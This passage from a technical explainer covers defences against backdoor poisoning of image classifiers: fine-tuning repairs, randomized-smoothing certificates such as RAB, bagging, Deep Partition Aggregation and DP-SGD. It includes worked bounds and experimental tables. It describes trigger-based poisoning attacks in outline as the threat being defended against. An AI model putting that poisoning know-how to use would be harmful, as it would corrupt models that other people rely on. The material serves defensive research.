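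With 5 per cent of the training images, average ASR fell to 2.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, and to 0.4 per cent on Tiny ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 1.5, 0.3 and 3.3 points respectively. On CIFAR-10, BadNets had the highest remaining ASR, at 10.9 per cent, although FT-SAM reduced it to 2.8 per cent in the same tests. The repair took 50 passes through 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Training the backdoored network had taken 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 40 times as many image presentations.

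Identifying the target class correctly matters less than the design suggests. When Iwahana and colleagues skipped step 2 and used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each iteration, ASR on CIFAR-10 was still only 4.7 per cent. This is reassuring, since a defender can be wrong about the target class. The main drawback was lower accuracy, which on Tiny ImageNet was 5 points below that with the flagged class. However, the method assumes a single target class, and the researchers leave attacks with several targets to future work.

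### Learning rate and clean data

The learning rate sets how far the weights move for a given gradient. Zhu et al. and Iwahana et al. both used 0.01 for their repairs, and Iwahana et al. had trained the backdoored networks at 0.1. If the rate is too low, the weights and clean accuracy barely change, and a defender can easily mistake the stable accuracy for a successful repair. If it is too high, accuracy on held-out clean images falls and may not recover.

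Raising the learning rate does not reliably solve the problem of small gradients. Zhu and colleagues used the same learning rate for ordinary fine-tuning as for the original training, and ASR was still 82 per cent afterwards. But other settings clearly matter. In Karim and colleagues' tests, ordinary fine-tuning recovered the true class of 81 per cent of images with a blended trigger, so ASR can't have been above 19 per cent. Both groups used CIFAR-10, the same type of network and a poisoning rate of 10 per cent.

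The strength of the added penalty or disturbance must be chosen just as carefully. On traffic signs, Iwahana and colleagues had to raise $\beta$ to 2.0 before some backdoors disappeared, compared with 0.1 on Tiny ImageNet. They had the triggers, so they could test whether the backdoors were gone. A defender without the triggers can plant a backdoor in a similar network and choose settings that remove it, as Wu and Wang suggested for pruning.

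The smallest workable clean set depends on the method and the data. Against BadNets on CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues repaired a network with only ten images, one per class, leaving an ASR of 7 per cent and an accuracy of 84 per cent. With the same ten images, FT-SAM left an ASR of 10 per cent and an accuracy of 74 per cent. On traffic signs, cutting the clean set from 5 to 1 per cent of the training data lowered the network's accuracy after repair by the reconstruction method from 94 to 70 per cent, while ASR fell to zero. A defender who had kept some images back would notice the drop in accuracy by testing the network on them.

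More clean data doesn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the reconstruction method left BadNets with an ASR of 4 per cent when it used 1 per cent of the training images, but 14 per cent when it used 10 per cent. Clean accuracy rose slightly, so a defender would have seen only an improvement. Ordinary fine-tuning was even more erratic. In Zhu and colleagues' tests against the Trojan attack, ASR was 99.7 per cent with 1 per cent of the images, 35.5 per cent with 5 per cent and 99.6 per cent with 10 per cent. A single run that appears to remove a backdoor is therefore weak evidence that its settings work reliably.

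These experiments mostly draw the clean images from the same distribution as the training data, which many defenders cannot do. Song and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues showing that the source of the clean data can substantially change the result of a repair. Suppose a defender repairs a traffic-sign network with sharp daylight photographs, but the network will run on blurred images from a moving car. Fine-tuning may damage features that only the blurred images need, and the Fisher penalty would not protect them because it measures importance on the daylight photographs. Accuracy on other daylight photographs would not reveal this damage, so the defender has to test on labelled images from the car's own camera.

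## How randomized smoothing certifies a prediction against backdoors

Randomized smoothing can prove that small triggers in the training data did not change the prediction for a particular input. This guarantee is narrow, but neither pruning nor fine-tuning can guarantee that a backdoor is gone.

### The smoothed classifier

Researchers first used smoothing against adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool an ordinary network with no backdoor. Let $f$ be a trained classifier and $x$ an input. The noise $\varepsilon$ consists of an independent Gaussian random number for each pixel, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ is most likely to choose for a noisy copy of $x$:

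$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x + \varepsilon) = c\big), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least $p_A$ and every other class a probability of at most $p_B$. Then $g$ gives the same answer for every altered input $x + \delta$ that satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

The right-hand side is the certified radius. The norm $\|\delta\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.841 into 1 and 0.977 into 2.

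Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this result in 2019. Earlier proofs gave smaller radii, and theirs was the first to give the largest radius that can be proved from the classifier's vote shares alone (Rose and Oprea, 2026, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*).

The certified radius grows with the noise level $\sigma$ and with the top class's lead over the runner-up, but more noise usually shrinks that lead. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the two classes have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, the radius is 0.64. If doubling $\sigma$ changes the probabilities to 70 and 30 per cent, the radius falls to 0.52.

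Adding noise only to the test input does not protect against a backdoor, because the radius describes how $g$ responds to changes in $x$, and the attacker has already changed $f$.

### Training and prediction as one function

Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, points out that the theory applies to any function, so $x$ need not be an image and $f$ need not be a neural network. One such function, $h(x, D)$, takes a training set $D$ and a test input $x$, trains a network on $D$ and returns that network's prediction for $x$. Because $D$ is an input to $h$, poisoning the training set changes the input to $h$.

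Several groups extended randomized smoothing to training data at about the same time. In *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020; not the group that developed Neural Cleanse) added noise to the training images, their labels and the test input. Rosenfeld and his co-authors dealt with attackers who change only labels. *RAB* adds Gaussian noise to the training images but not to the labels. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts Rosenfeld's method, which covers discrete changes to labels, with *RAB*, which covers continuous changes to pixels.

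The smoothed classifier now depends on the training set as well:

$$g(x, D) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(h(x, D + \varepsilon) = c\big)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ contains separate noise for every pixel of every training image. Each draw of $\varepsilon$ gives one noisy training set, one trained network and one vote.

An attacker adds a pattern $\delta_i$ to training image $i$, with $\delta_i = 0$ for images left untouched. The size of the whole attack is

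$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i \|\delta_i\|_2^2}$$

The patterns may differ from image to image, so the certificate also covers attacks that compute a new trigger for each image, which Neural Cleanse handles poorly.

### Telling poisoned data from clean data

The proof treats the problem as a guessing game. An observer knows two versions of a training set, one with the triggers and one without. Someone picks a version by tossing a coin, adds noise to it and shows the result to the observer, who has to guess which version it was. This is easy when the noise is weak compared with the triggers, but as the noise gets stronger, the observer's best guess becomes little better than chance.

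The best way to tell which version the noisy data came from is to compare how probable the data are under each, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma. With Gaussian noise, this comparison depends only on where the data lie along the straight line between the two versions. Even with millions of pixels, the problem therefore reduces to telling apart two bell curves whose centres are $d/\sigma$ standard deviations apart. The best strategy guesses correctly with probability $\Phi(d/2\sigma)$.

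The observer could, for example, train a network on the noisy data and guess "poisoned" whenever it predicts the attacker's target. This strategy can't beat the best possible one, so the best strategy's success limits how much the network's predictions can differ between the clean and poisoned versions.

The defender has only the poisoned version, so the vote takes place on that. If networks trained on noisy copies of it choose class A with probability $p_A$, then networks trained on noisy copies of the version without triggers choose A with probability at least

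$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - d/\sigma\big)$$

and choose any other class with probability at most

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + d/\sigma\big)$$

Class A is certain to win both votes if the first number is larger than the second. Since $\Phi$ is an increasing function, it is enough to compare the expressions inside it:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma} > \Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \frac{d}{\sigma} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad d < \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

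This is the same radius as for a test input, except that it now limits the total change to the training set. If the attacker adds one trigger $\delta$ to $r$ images, then $d = \sqrt{r}\,\|\delta\|_2$, which gives the bound in *RAB*:

$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt{r}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

If an attacker poisons four times as many images and the votes stay the same, the trigger's norm must be half as large to stay within the bound.

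*RAB* also proves that any attack that violates the condition would change the smoothed answer of some classifier with the same vote shares. This classifier is contrived, since its votes have to match the best possible strategy in the guessing game. An ordinary network might well resist the same attack, so an attacker does not necessarily control a prediction that lacks a certificate. But vote shares alone cannot provide a better bound, so one would have to use facts about how networks learn.

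### The RAB algorithm

The defender chooses the noise level $\sigma$, the number of networks $N$ and an error rate $\alpha$. *RAB* then has a training stage, which the defender carries out once, and a prediction stage.

1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep the labels as they are.
2. Train a network on the noisy set.
3. Compute a hash of the trained model's file, a fixed-length number that depends on every bit of the file. Use it as the seed for drawing one noise vector $u$, with the same $\sigma$, and store $u$ with the network.
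4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $N$ networks.

The prediction stage takes a test input, an assumed trigger norm and an assumed number of poisoned examples $r$.

5. Add each network's stored vector $u$ to the test input, run the network on the result and record its vote.
6. Take the two classes with the most votes. From their counts, compute a lower confidence bound $p_A$ for the winner and an upper bound $p_B$ for the runner-up.
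7. If $p_A$ is greater than $p_B$, compute the certified radius for $r$ poisoned examples.
8. If the radius is at least as large as the assumed trigger norm, return the winning class and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 adds the stored noise because the networks were trained only on noisy images and classify noise-free ones poorly. On ImageNette, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20 to about 80 per cent.

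Because of the hash, each trained network always produces the same noise $u$, so adding $u$ is part of how that network makes its prediction. The proof still applies because it places no restriction on how a network predicts. According to the paper, drawing independent noise for each test input would give a weaker bound.

Step 6 is necessary because the votes are only a sample. If 900 of 1,000 networks choose class A, the true probability that a network chooses A could be somewhat lower than 0.9. The confidence bound allows for this, so the certificate is wrong with probability at most $\alpha$.

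That error rate applies to a single test input. Wang and colleagues divide $\alpha$ by the number of inputs in a batch so that all the certificates hold simultaneously with the stated confidence. They also note that the defender can use the same networks for every input.

Some simpler classifiers don't need sampling. A K-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an input the most common label among the $K$ training examples most similar to it. With Gaussian noise and distances rounded to a fixed number of levels, *RAB* computes the exact probability of each outcome without training anything, so the defender needs no confidence bound. The running time grows with the square of the number of training examples, or in direct proportion to that number when $K$ is 1.

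### A worked certificate

Suppose there are two classes and 900 of 1,000 networks vote for class A, with an error rate of 0.001. The figures that follow are calculated from the bound, not measured in experiments.

The standard lower confidence bound for 900 votes out of 1,000 is about 0.867, so $p_A = 0.867$. With two classes, $p_B = 1 - p_A = 0.133$. The inverse normal function gives 1.114 for the first and −1.114 for the second. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the bound becomes

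$$\|\delta\|_2 < \frac{0.5}{2\sqrt{r}}\,(1.114 + 1.114) = \frac{0.557}{\sqrt{r}}$$

For a trigger of norm 0.1, this holds if $r$ is below $(0.557/0.1)^2$, or about 31. At $\sigma = 0.2$, the numerator is 0.223 and the limit is 4 poisoned examples.

| $\sigma$ | Votes for class A | $p_A$ | Radius for one poisoned example | Poisoned examples covered at norm 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.557 | 31 |
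| 0.2 | 900 of 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.223 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 1.23 | 151 |
| 0.2 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.993 | 0.493 | 24 |

The comparison between noise levels assumes that the votes are the same at each level. This favours the higher level, because in practice networks trained with more noise tend to disagree with each other more.

If the attacker poisoned only 10 examples, $d = 0.1 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 0.316$, and $d/\sigma$ is about 0.632 at the higher noise level. An observer playing the guessing game would be right about 62 per cent of the time at best. Without the triggers, class A's probability would have been at least $\Phi(1.114 - 0.632)$, or about 68 per cent, so A would have won comfortably.

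If the defender wants 1,000 certificates all to hold at once, the error rate allowed for each falls to one in a million. With 900 votes, $p_A$ then drops to about 0.848, and the limit at $\sigma = 0.5$ falls from 31 poisoned examples to 26.

*RAB* also derives a bound for uniform noise, but it is weaker. For a trigger that changes one pixel by 0.1, with the same votes and the same standard deviation of 0.5, the uniform bound covers 7 poisoned examples and the Gaussian bound covers 31. Spreading the trigger over four pixels, each changed by 0.05, keeps its norm at 0.1 and the Gaussian bound at 31, but reduces the uniform bound to 3.

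### Triggers that are too large

A norm of 0.1 is very small when pixel values run from 0 for black to 1 for white. A trigger of that norm spread evenly over a 28-by-28 greyscale image would change each pixel by only 0.0036, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Now suppose the trigger is a white square of nine pixels on a black background. It changes nine pixels by 1, so its norm is √9 = 3. Even if the attacker poisoned a single image and all 1,000 networks agreed, the radius at $\sigma = 0.5$ would be only 1.23, because at an error rate of 0.001 a unanimous vote shows only that the true probability is at least $0.001^{1/1000}$, or 0.993.

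Training more networks increases the radius very slowly. With 10,000 unanimous votes, the radius would be 1.60, and a radius of 3 would require about 7 billion. Adding more noise increases the radius faster, but with 1,000 unanimous votes, $\sigma$ would have to be at least 1.22 to reach 3, which is more than the whole range from black to white. If the attacker had poisoned 100 images, $\sigma$ would have to be ten times as large.

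Certification is hard when the noise barely hides the poisoning. If the change to the data has a norm of 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$, an observer could tell the noisy poisoned data from the noisy clean data 99.9 per cent of the time. The proof therefore has to allow for networks that have learned the trigger.

The sunglasses are much larger. Suppose they cover 300 pixels of a colour photograph and change each pixel's three colour values by 0.3, which gives a norm of 0.3 × √900 = 9. For the 57 poisoned faces that Chen and colleagues used, $d$ would be about 68, roughly 55 times the largest value that 1,000 unanimous votes could certify.

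### What the certificate compares

The proof compares two training sets that differ only in the triggers added to the training images. Both sets contain the attacker's other changes.

| | Situation the defender is in | Situation in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | With triggers | Without triggers |
| Training labels | As the attacker left them | As the attacker left them |
| Test input | With the trigger, if the attacker added it | The same input |

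For the sunglasses attack, the comparison set contains the same 57 photographs without the sunglasses, still labelled as the target. A certificate would show that the sunglasses in the training data did not affect the answer, but the 57 false labels could still have affected it. *RAB* says that its method does not protect against attacks that change labels. This problem does not arise in a clean-label attack, because the labels are already correct and the comparison set is therefore the true clean data.

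The certificate also compares predictions on the same test input. If that input shows someone in sunglasses, the certificate doesn't guarantee that the network would name the same person without them. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the prediction must stay the same when both the training data and the test input change. It notes that some earlier definitions did not cover such joint changes.

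With Gaussian noise, the stricter guarantee costs little. The defender has to add genuinely random noise to the test input, and the trigger on that input then counts towards the total:

$$d = \sqrt{r\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + \|\delta\|_2^2} = \sqrt{r+1}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

The trigger on the test input therefore counts as much as one more poisoned example. If the votes stayed the same, the limit in the worked certificate would fall from 31 to 30.

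Even the stricter guarantee doesn't ensure that a prediction is correct. Rosenfeld stresses that if a certified prediction is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack too. He thinks this kind of guarantee suits individual decisions such as granting a loan or parole, where people want to know that nobody forced the outcome by tampering with the data. It's less useful for a face recogniser at a door, because a certified prediction could still let the wrong person in.

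The certificate also depends on an assumption about the size of the attack, which the defender can't check. If they assume 10 poisoned examples and there are 50, a prediction certified for 10 may have no guarantee. If the limit on $d$ is reported, the defender doesn't have to choose $r$ and the trigger norm separately, but they still have to judge whether a real attacker would stay below that limit.

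### Counting changed labels

Wang and colleagues instead measure an attack by the number of values it changes, which lets them cover labels. They join the training pixels, the training labels and the test input into one list. To add noise, they keep each entry with probability $\beta$ and otherwise replace it with another permitted value chosen at random. The certified radius is the number of entries that the attacker can change, by any amount, without altering the smoothed prediction. Turning a pixel from black to white counts as one change, and so does replacing a label.

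This includes everything that a backdoor attacker does, but the certified radius was tiny. The experiment used 100 training images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, converted to black and white, with $\beta$ at 0.9 and 10,000 networks. The method guaranteed a correct answer for 36 per cent of the test images if the attacker made at most two changes. Even the smallest backdoor with a false label needs three changes: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test input.

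The hypothesis-testing argument explains why the radius is so small. When an entry has two possible values and the noise flips it 10 per cent of the time, an observer can guess the original value from the noisy one with 90 per cent accuracy. Certifying a prediction against one change requires a $p_A$ above 0.944, against two changes above 0.9938, and against three above 0.99931413. A unanimous vote of 10,000 networks at an error rate of 0.001 gives a lower bound on $p_A$ of 0.99930946, just below the threshold for three changes. With those settings, no vote could have certified an image against even the smallest such backdoor.

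Noise on labels also does more harm than noise on pixels. Rose and Oprea explain that an image remains recognisable when every pixel is slightly noisy, but the label is the only information about what the network should learn. In their tests against attackers who change both images and labels, label noise improved on plain subsampling only when there were two classes.

An attacker who changes only labels is easier to defend against, because the images stay fixed. Rosenfeld and his co-authors use an existing network to turn each image into a list of features, then fit a linear classifier to those features. For a given test input, they compute one fixed weight per training example. The classifier's answer depends only on whether the weighted sum of the training labels, each 0 or 1, reaches one half. Evaluating a new set of randomly flipped labels then takes one sum instead of a training run.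 They bound the vote share directly with a formula, so their certificate holds with certainty. But it doesn't cover triggers, so it isn't enough against an ordinary backdoor attack.

### Training on random subsets

In *RAB*, every network trains on every poisoned example, so the bound shrinks as $r$ grows. Rose and Oprea combine noise with bagging, in which each network trains on a small random sample of the data. If the attacker has poisoned $m$ of the $n$ training examples and each sample consists of $k$ examples drawn with replacement, a sample includes $km/n$ poisoned examples on average.

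For an attack that leaves labels alone, the most that any class's probability can change is

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} P(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s}\,\|\delta\|_2}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a sample contains $s$ poisoned examples. With two classes, the prediction is safe if $p_A - \tau$ is above one half.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training images carry a trigger of norm 0.1, each network trains on 100 images, and $\sigma$ is 0.5. A network then receives 10 poisoned images on average, and $\tau$ is at most 0.248. If $p_A$ is 0.867 as before, class A still has a probability of at least 0.619. The certificate covers 1,000 poisoned images, whereas it covers only 31 if every network trains on all the data.

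Bagging can also cover large triggers and changed labels, provided few examples are poisoned. The defender adds no noise and assumes that a single poisoned example is enough to corrupt a network completely. A class's probability can then change by at most the probability that a sample contains a poisoned example:

$$\tau = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{m}{n}\right)^k$$

With the same invented figures, this covers up to 45 poisoned images out of 10,000, whatever trigger and labels the attacker chose. The comparison is now with the true clean data, but the test input must still be the same on both sides of the comparison.

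Both calculations assume that networks trained on 100 images agree as strongly as networks trained on 10,000, which is unlikely for a difficult task. A smaller sample leaves out more poisoned examples but also gives each network less to learn from. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand well how to balance subsampling against noise. They recommend bagging alone for large triggers.

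## Certified accuracy and cost in experiments

In the first experiments, smoothing over training data produced certificates, but only for very small attacks. Even for these attacks, fewer than half of the triggered inputs tested got an answer that was both correct and certified.

### The first certificates

In their 2020 experiment, Wang and colleagues used two-layer networks and certified 36 per cent of 1,000 test digits against two changes. An attacker could change any of the 79,284 entries in the 100 training digits, their labels and the test image. A typical noisy training set had ten wrong labels. They concluded that certification was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effect.

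### RAB on three image datasets

*RAB* tested harder tasks, with ten classes each. It fine-tuned pretrained networks on a small, partly poisoned subset of the training data: 0.1 per cent of MNIST (60 handwritten digits), 0.1 per cent of CIFAR-10 (50 images) or 1 per cent of ImageNette. The vote used 1,000 networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNette. The noise level σ was 0.5 on MNIST and 0.2 on the other two.

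The attacker used one of three triggers, each with a norm of 0.1: a single pixel in the middle of the image, four pixels, or a fixed noise pattern blended into the whole image.

For comparison, the researchers ran three defences that delete suspicious training examples before training. Activation clustering groups the examples by their activations in the last hidden layer and removes the anomalous ones. Spectral signatures uses matrix decomposition to look for anomalies, and the sphere defence looks for them after reducing the data to fewer dimensions. Like *RAB*, all three need the training data, but they offer no guarantee.

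All figures in the table are percentages. The first column of figures gives clean accuracy without and with *RAB*, and the last four columns give recovered accuracy.

| Data and trigger | Clean accuracy, without / with RAB | Certified accuracy, RAB | RAB | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Sphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one pixel | 92.7 / 92.6 | 23.5 | 41.2 | 64.3 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
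| MNIST, four pixels | 92.7 / 92.6 | 24.1 | 40.7 | 56.9 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, blended | 92.9 / 92.6 | 23.1 | 39.6 | 63.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, one pixel | 59.9 / 56.7 | 24.5 | 42.9 | 31.4 | 31.2 | 16.5 |
| CIFAR-10, four pixels | 59.4 / 56.8 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 28.9 | 31.4 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10, blended | 60.5 / 56.8 | 24.1 | 42.8 | 27.4 | 28.0 | 16.5 |
| ImageNette, one pixel | 93.0 / 91.6 | 15.9 | 38.6 | 44.7 | 47.8 | 29.6 |
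| ImageNette, four pixels | 93.7 / 91.5 | 12.6 | 38.4 | 54.2 | 52.8 | 42.1 |
| ImageNette, blended | 94.8 / 91.8 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 46.3 | 18.4 | 31.0 |

*RAB* lowered clean accuracy by at most 3.7 points. It recovered more true classes than the other defences on CIFAR-10, but activation clustering recovered more on MNIST and ImageNette. A defender who cares only about recovered accuracy would therefore sometimes choose activation clustering, although it doesn't provide the certificate that *RAB* does.

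Certified accuracy is lower than recovered accuracy because a certificate requires a clear majority. Suppose only two classes receive votes and σ is 0.2. To certify a prediction, the lower bound on the winner's probability must exceed 69 per cent against one poisoned example of norm 0.1, and 94 per cent against ten such examples. If σ is 0.5, the thresholds are 58 and 74 per cent.

The paper does not state how many poisoned examples its certified figures cover. Its formula for certified accuracy compares the radius for the whole attack with the norm of one trigger. Taken literally, the formula would cover only one poisoned example.

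### Which inputs the percentages count

The certified and recovered figures count only triggered inputs that fooled the undefended network. Suppose the trigger fools that network on 100 of 1,000 test images. A certified accuracy of 24 per cent then means 24 images, even if the vote also certifies many of the other 900. This selection probably makes the results look worse than they would over all triggered inputs, because images whose predicted class a tiny trigger can change tend to be those the network classified with the least confidence.

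Triggers of this size are not very reliable to begin with. *RAB* reports separate tests with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of each example. With triggers of norm 0.1 in 2 per cent of the training data, ASR was 0.2 per cent on MNIST, 13 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-10 and about 3 per cent on ImageNet photographs. A single-pixel trigger of norm 1.0 in 10 per cent of the CIFAR-10 data succeeded 96 per cent of the time. The attacks that the method can certify against are therefore often too weak to be much use to an attacker.

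The model was fine-tuned on only fifty images across ten classes, which helps explain why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 60 per cent. The certificate also covers only the fine-tuning data. The proof treats the pretrained weights as fixed, so if they already contain a backdoor, it is present on both sides of the comparison and the certificate does not rule it out.

*RAB* also tested K-nearest-neighbour classifiers, for which its method can compute vote shares exactly. In spam detection on 4,601 emails, certified accuracy was 33 to 42 per cent, and clean accuracy fell only from 98.7 to 98.4 per cent. The three comparison defences recovered fewer than 10 per cent of the true classes, though they were at a disadvantage because this classifier has no hidden layer for them to examine. The method did much worse on images, where certified accuracy was below 2 per cent. On CIFAR-10, the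 classifier recognised only 22 per cent of clean images even without noise.

### More noise, larger radius, lower accuracy

A larger σ can certify larger triggers but makes the networks less accurate. The table gives figures from the DP-SGD tests at two noise levels, for ImageNet photographs with a single-pixel trigger of norm 1.0 in 10 per cent of the training data.

| | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
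| Clean accuracy | 75.4% | 63.5% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.05 | 52.5% | 37.3% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.2 | 41.6% | 30.1% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 | 19.7% | 21.0% |
| Certified predictions at radius 0.5, right or wrong | 25.0% | 37.6% |

Doubling the noise from σ = 0.5 to σ = 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 12 points and raised certified accuracy only at the largest radius, by 1.3 points. It produced many more certificates at that radius, but most of the additional ones were for wrong answers. The share of inputs with a wrong but certified answer rose from 5.3 per cent to 16.6 per cent. A defender who reports only the number of certified predictions can therefore make a worse classifier look better. All of these radii are smaller than the attacker's trigger, so the table shows the trade-off but not protection against that attack.

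*RAB* also reports that certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero beyond a certain radius. This happens because the limited number of votes caps the radius even when all the networks agree. At σ = 0.2, the cap is 0.37 with the 200 networks used for ImageNette, compared with 0.49 for 1,000. The nearest-neighbour classifiers have no such cap because their vote shares are exact.

The researchers saw no significant improvement in certified accuracy when they used DP-SGD instead of ordinary training. They had hoped it would raise certified accuracy by making the networks less sensitive to poisoned data.

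### Fitting the noise to each image

A single noise level is a compromise between images that the network recognises easily and images that it barely recognises. *Cert-SSB* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the level separately for each image. "Sample-specific" in the method's full name refers to this noise, not to triggers that differ from image to image, which *RAB* already covers.

An invented example with two classes shows the possible gain. The table gives the winning class's probability followed by the certified radius.

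| | σ = 0.2 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred photograph | 90%, radius 0.26 | 55%, radius 0.13 |
| Sharp photograph | 99%, radius 0.47 | 90%, radius 1.28 |

If the defender uses the same noise level for both photographs, one of them gets a smaller certified radius than it could have. Using 0.2 for the blurred photograph and 1.0 for the sharp one gives each its larger radius.

Qiao and colleagues found this kind of variation in their experiments. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 network with a one-pixel trigger and measured how far 2,000 poisoned images were from the nearest point at which the network would change its answer. Most were within about 0.3, but many were much farther away. They then varied the noise on individual test images for a *RAB* model trained at σ = 1.0. One MNIST digit reached its largest radius, about 1.5, at a noise level of 0.8, and another reached about 1.3 near 0.9.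 A third had a small radius at every level. The noise experiment used three test images per dataset, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

The method works as follows.

1. Train a base model with a fixed noise level.
2. For each image, adjust the noise level step by step in the direction that increases the certified radius according to that model.
3. Add noise at these levels to the training images and train several networks on different noisy versions.
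4. Let the networks vote, and certify the result with a procedure that allows for different noise levels.

Step 4 is necessary because the usual proof compares two inputs under the same noise. If the defender computes the noise level from the image, changing the image can change the noise. Two neighbouring images could then receive different answers, each with a radius that includes the other image, so their certificates would contradict each other.

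Qiao and colleagues prevent this by storing the region each certificate covers and adjusting the regions so they don't overlap. An image's certificate can therefore depend on which other images the defender has already certified. Qiao and colleagues report better certification than earlier methods on several benchmark datasets.

### Certifying the training data and the test input together

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* uses a stricter definition that covers changes to both the training data and the test input. To meet it, the paper combines noise on the test input with a training method that limits the influence of individual examples, either Deep Partition Aggregation or DP-SGD.

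Deep Partition Aggregation, which Levine and Feizi published in 2021, is the simpler of the two.

1. Divide the training data into $N$ parts that do not overlap.
2. Train one network on each part.
3. Let the networks vote.

Each example the attacker adds or deletes affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 75 of 100 networks vote for class A and 20 for class B. If the attacker switches 27 votes from A to B, A still wins by 48 to 47, so the prediction is safe against 27 such examples, whatever their triggers or labels. This resembles the bagging certificate without noise, except that the parts don't overlap and the defender counts the votes exactly.

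In the 2026 experiments, each CIFAR-10 network trained on one of 100 parts of the dataset, which held 500 images. Each MNIST network trained on 300 to 600 images, depending on the number of parts. All the networks started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

To cover the test input too, the defender adds Gaussian noise to it before each network votes. If the attacker changes $R$ training examples and adds a trigger of norm $\rho$ to the test input, class A keeps a probability of at least

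$$(1-q)\;\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{p_A-q}{1-q}\right)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right), \qquad q=\frac{R}{N}$$

In the worst case, all the networks the attacker reaches would otherwise have voted for A. The fraction in the formula is A's share among the remaining networks, and the trigger on the test input then reduces that share. With two classes, the prediction is safe if the reduced share is above one half.

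DP-SGD is a version of gradient descent designed to protect privacy. Each training step works as follows.

1. Choose a random batch by including each training example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each chosen example and shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit.
3. Add up the gradients, add Gaussian noise and use the result to update the weights.

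The limit caps how far one example can push the weights in a single step, and the noise hides much of that push. The name refers to differential privacy, a guarantee that the result of a computation depends very little on any one person's record. If $D$ and $D'$ are two training sets that differ by the permitted changes, then for every set of outcomes $B$

$$P(B \mid D) \le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(B \mid D') + \delta$$

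When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small, the two training sets produce nearly the same results, which is also what a defender against backdoors wants. If $B$ is the event that the network chooses class A, rearranging the inequality shows that the probability of A is still at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p_A-\delta)$ after the change.

A single pair $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ gives a loose bound. The 2026 method computes the smallest possible $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$. This curve is called the privacy profile, and the method uses whichever point on it gives the best bound. It can also combine the profiles of different kinds of randomness numerically, so the defender can analyse the training method and the noise on the test input separately, then certify them together.

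The experiments used batches of about 128 images, a gradient limit of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 3. Eight epochs on CIFAR-10 take 3,125 steps. The paper notes that, with these settings, random batches and noise together behave much like plain Gaussian noise. Under this approximation, each changed example moves the two bell curves of the guessing game about 0.048 standard deviations apart.

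The next table uses these settings to calculate, rather than measure, how many changed training examples each method could cover. The estimates assume two classes, $p_A = 0.9$ and noise of 0.5 on the test input, and ignore sampling error.

| Norm of the trigger on the test input | Deep Partition Aggregation, 100 parts | DP-SGD, 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 26 |
| 0.25 | 30 | 24 |
| 0.65 | None | None |

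For DP-SGD, replacing a clean example with a poisoned one counts as two changes, a removal and an addition. Real networks would also have different vote shares under the two methods, so the table doesn't show which is better. The bottom row applies to both methods and shows that, with these votes, a trigger of norm 0.65 on the test input rules out a certificate even if the attacker hasn't changed the training data. The nine-pixel white square from the earlier example has a norm of 3. With Deep Partition Aggregation, the size of a trigger in the training data doesn't matter, but the noise still has to mask the trigger on the test input.

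Longer training with DP-SGD weakens the guarantee because each extra step is another chance for a poisoned example to influence the weights. Under the same approximation, training for four times as many epochs would halve the number of changes the guarantee covers. The paper confirms that certification gets worse with more epochs, so a defender may have to stop training before the network reaches its best accuracy.

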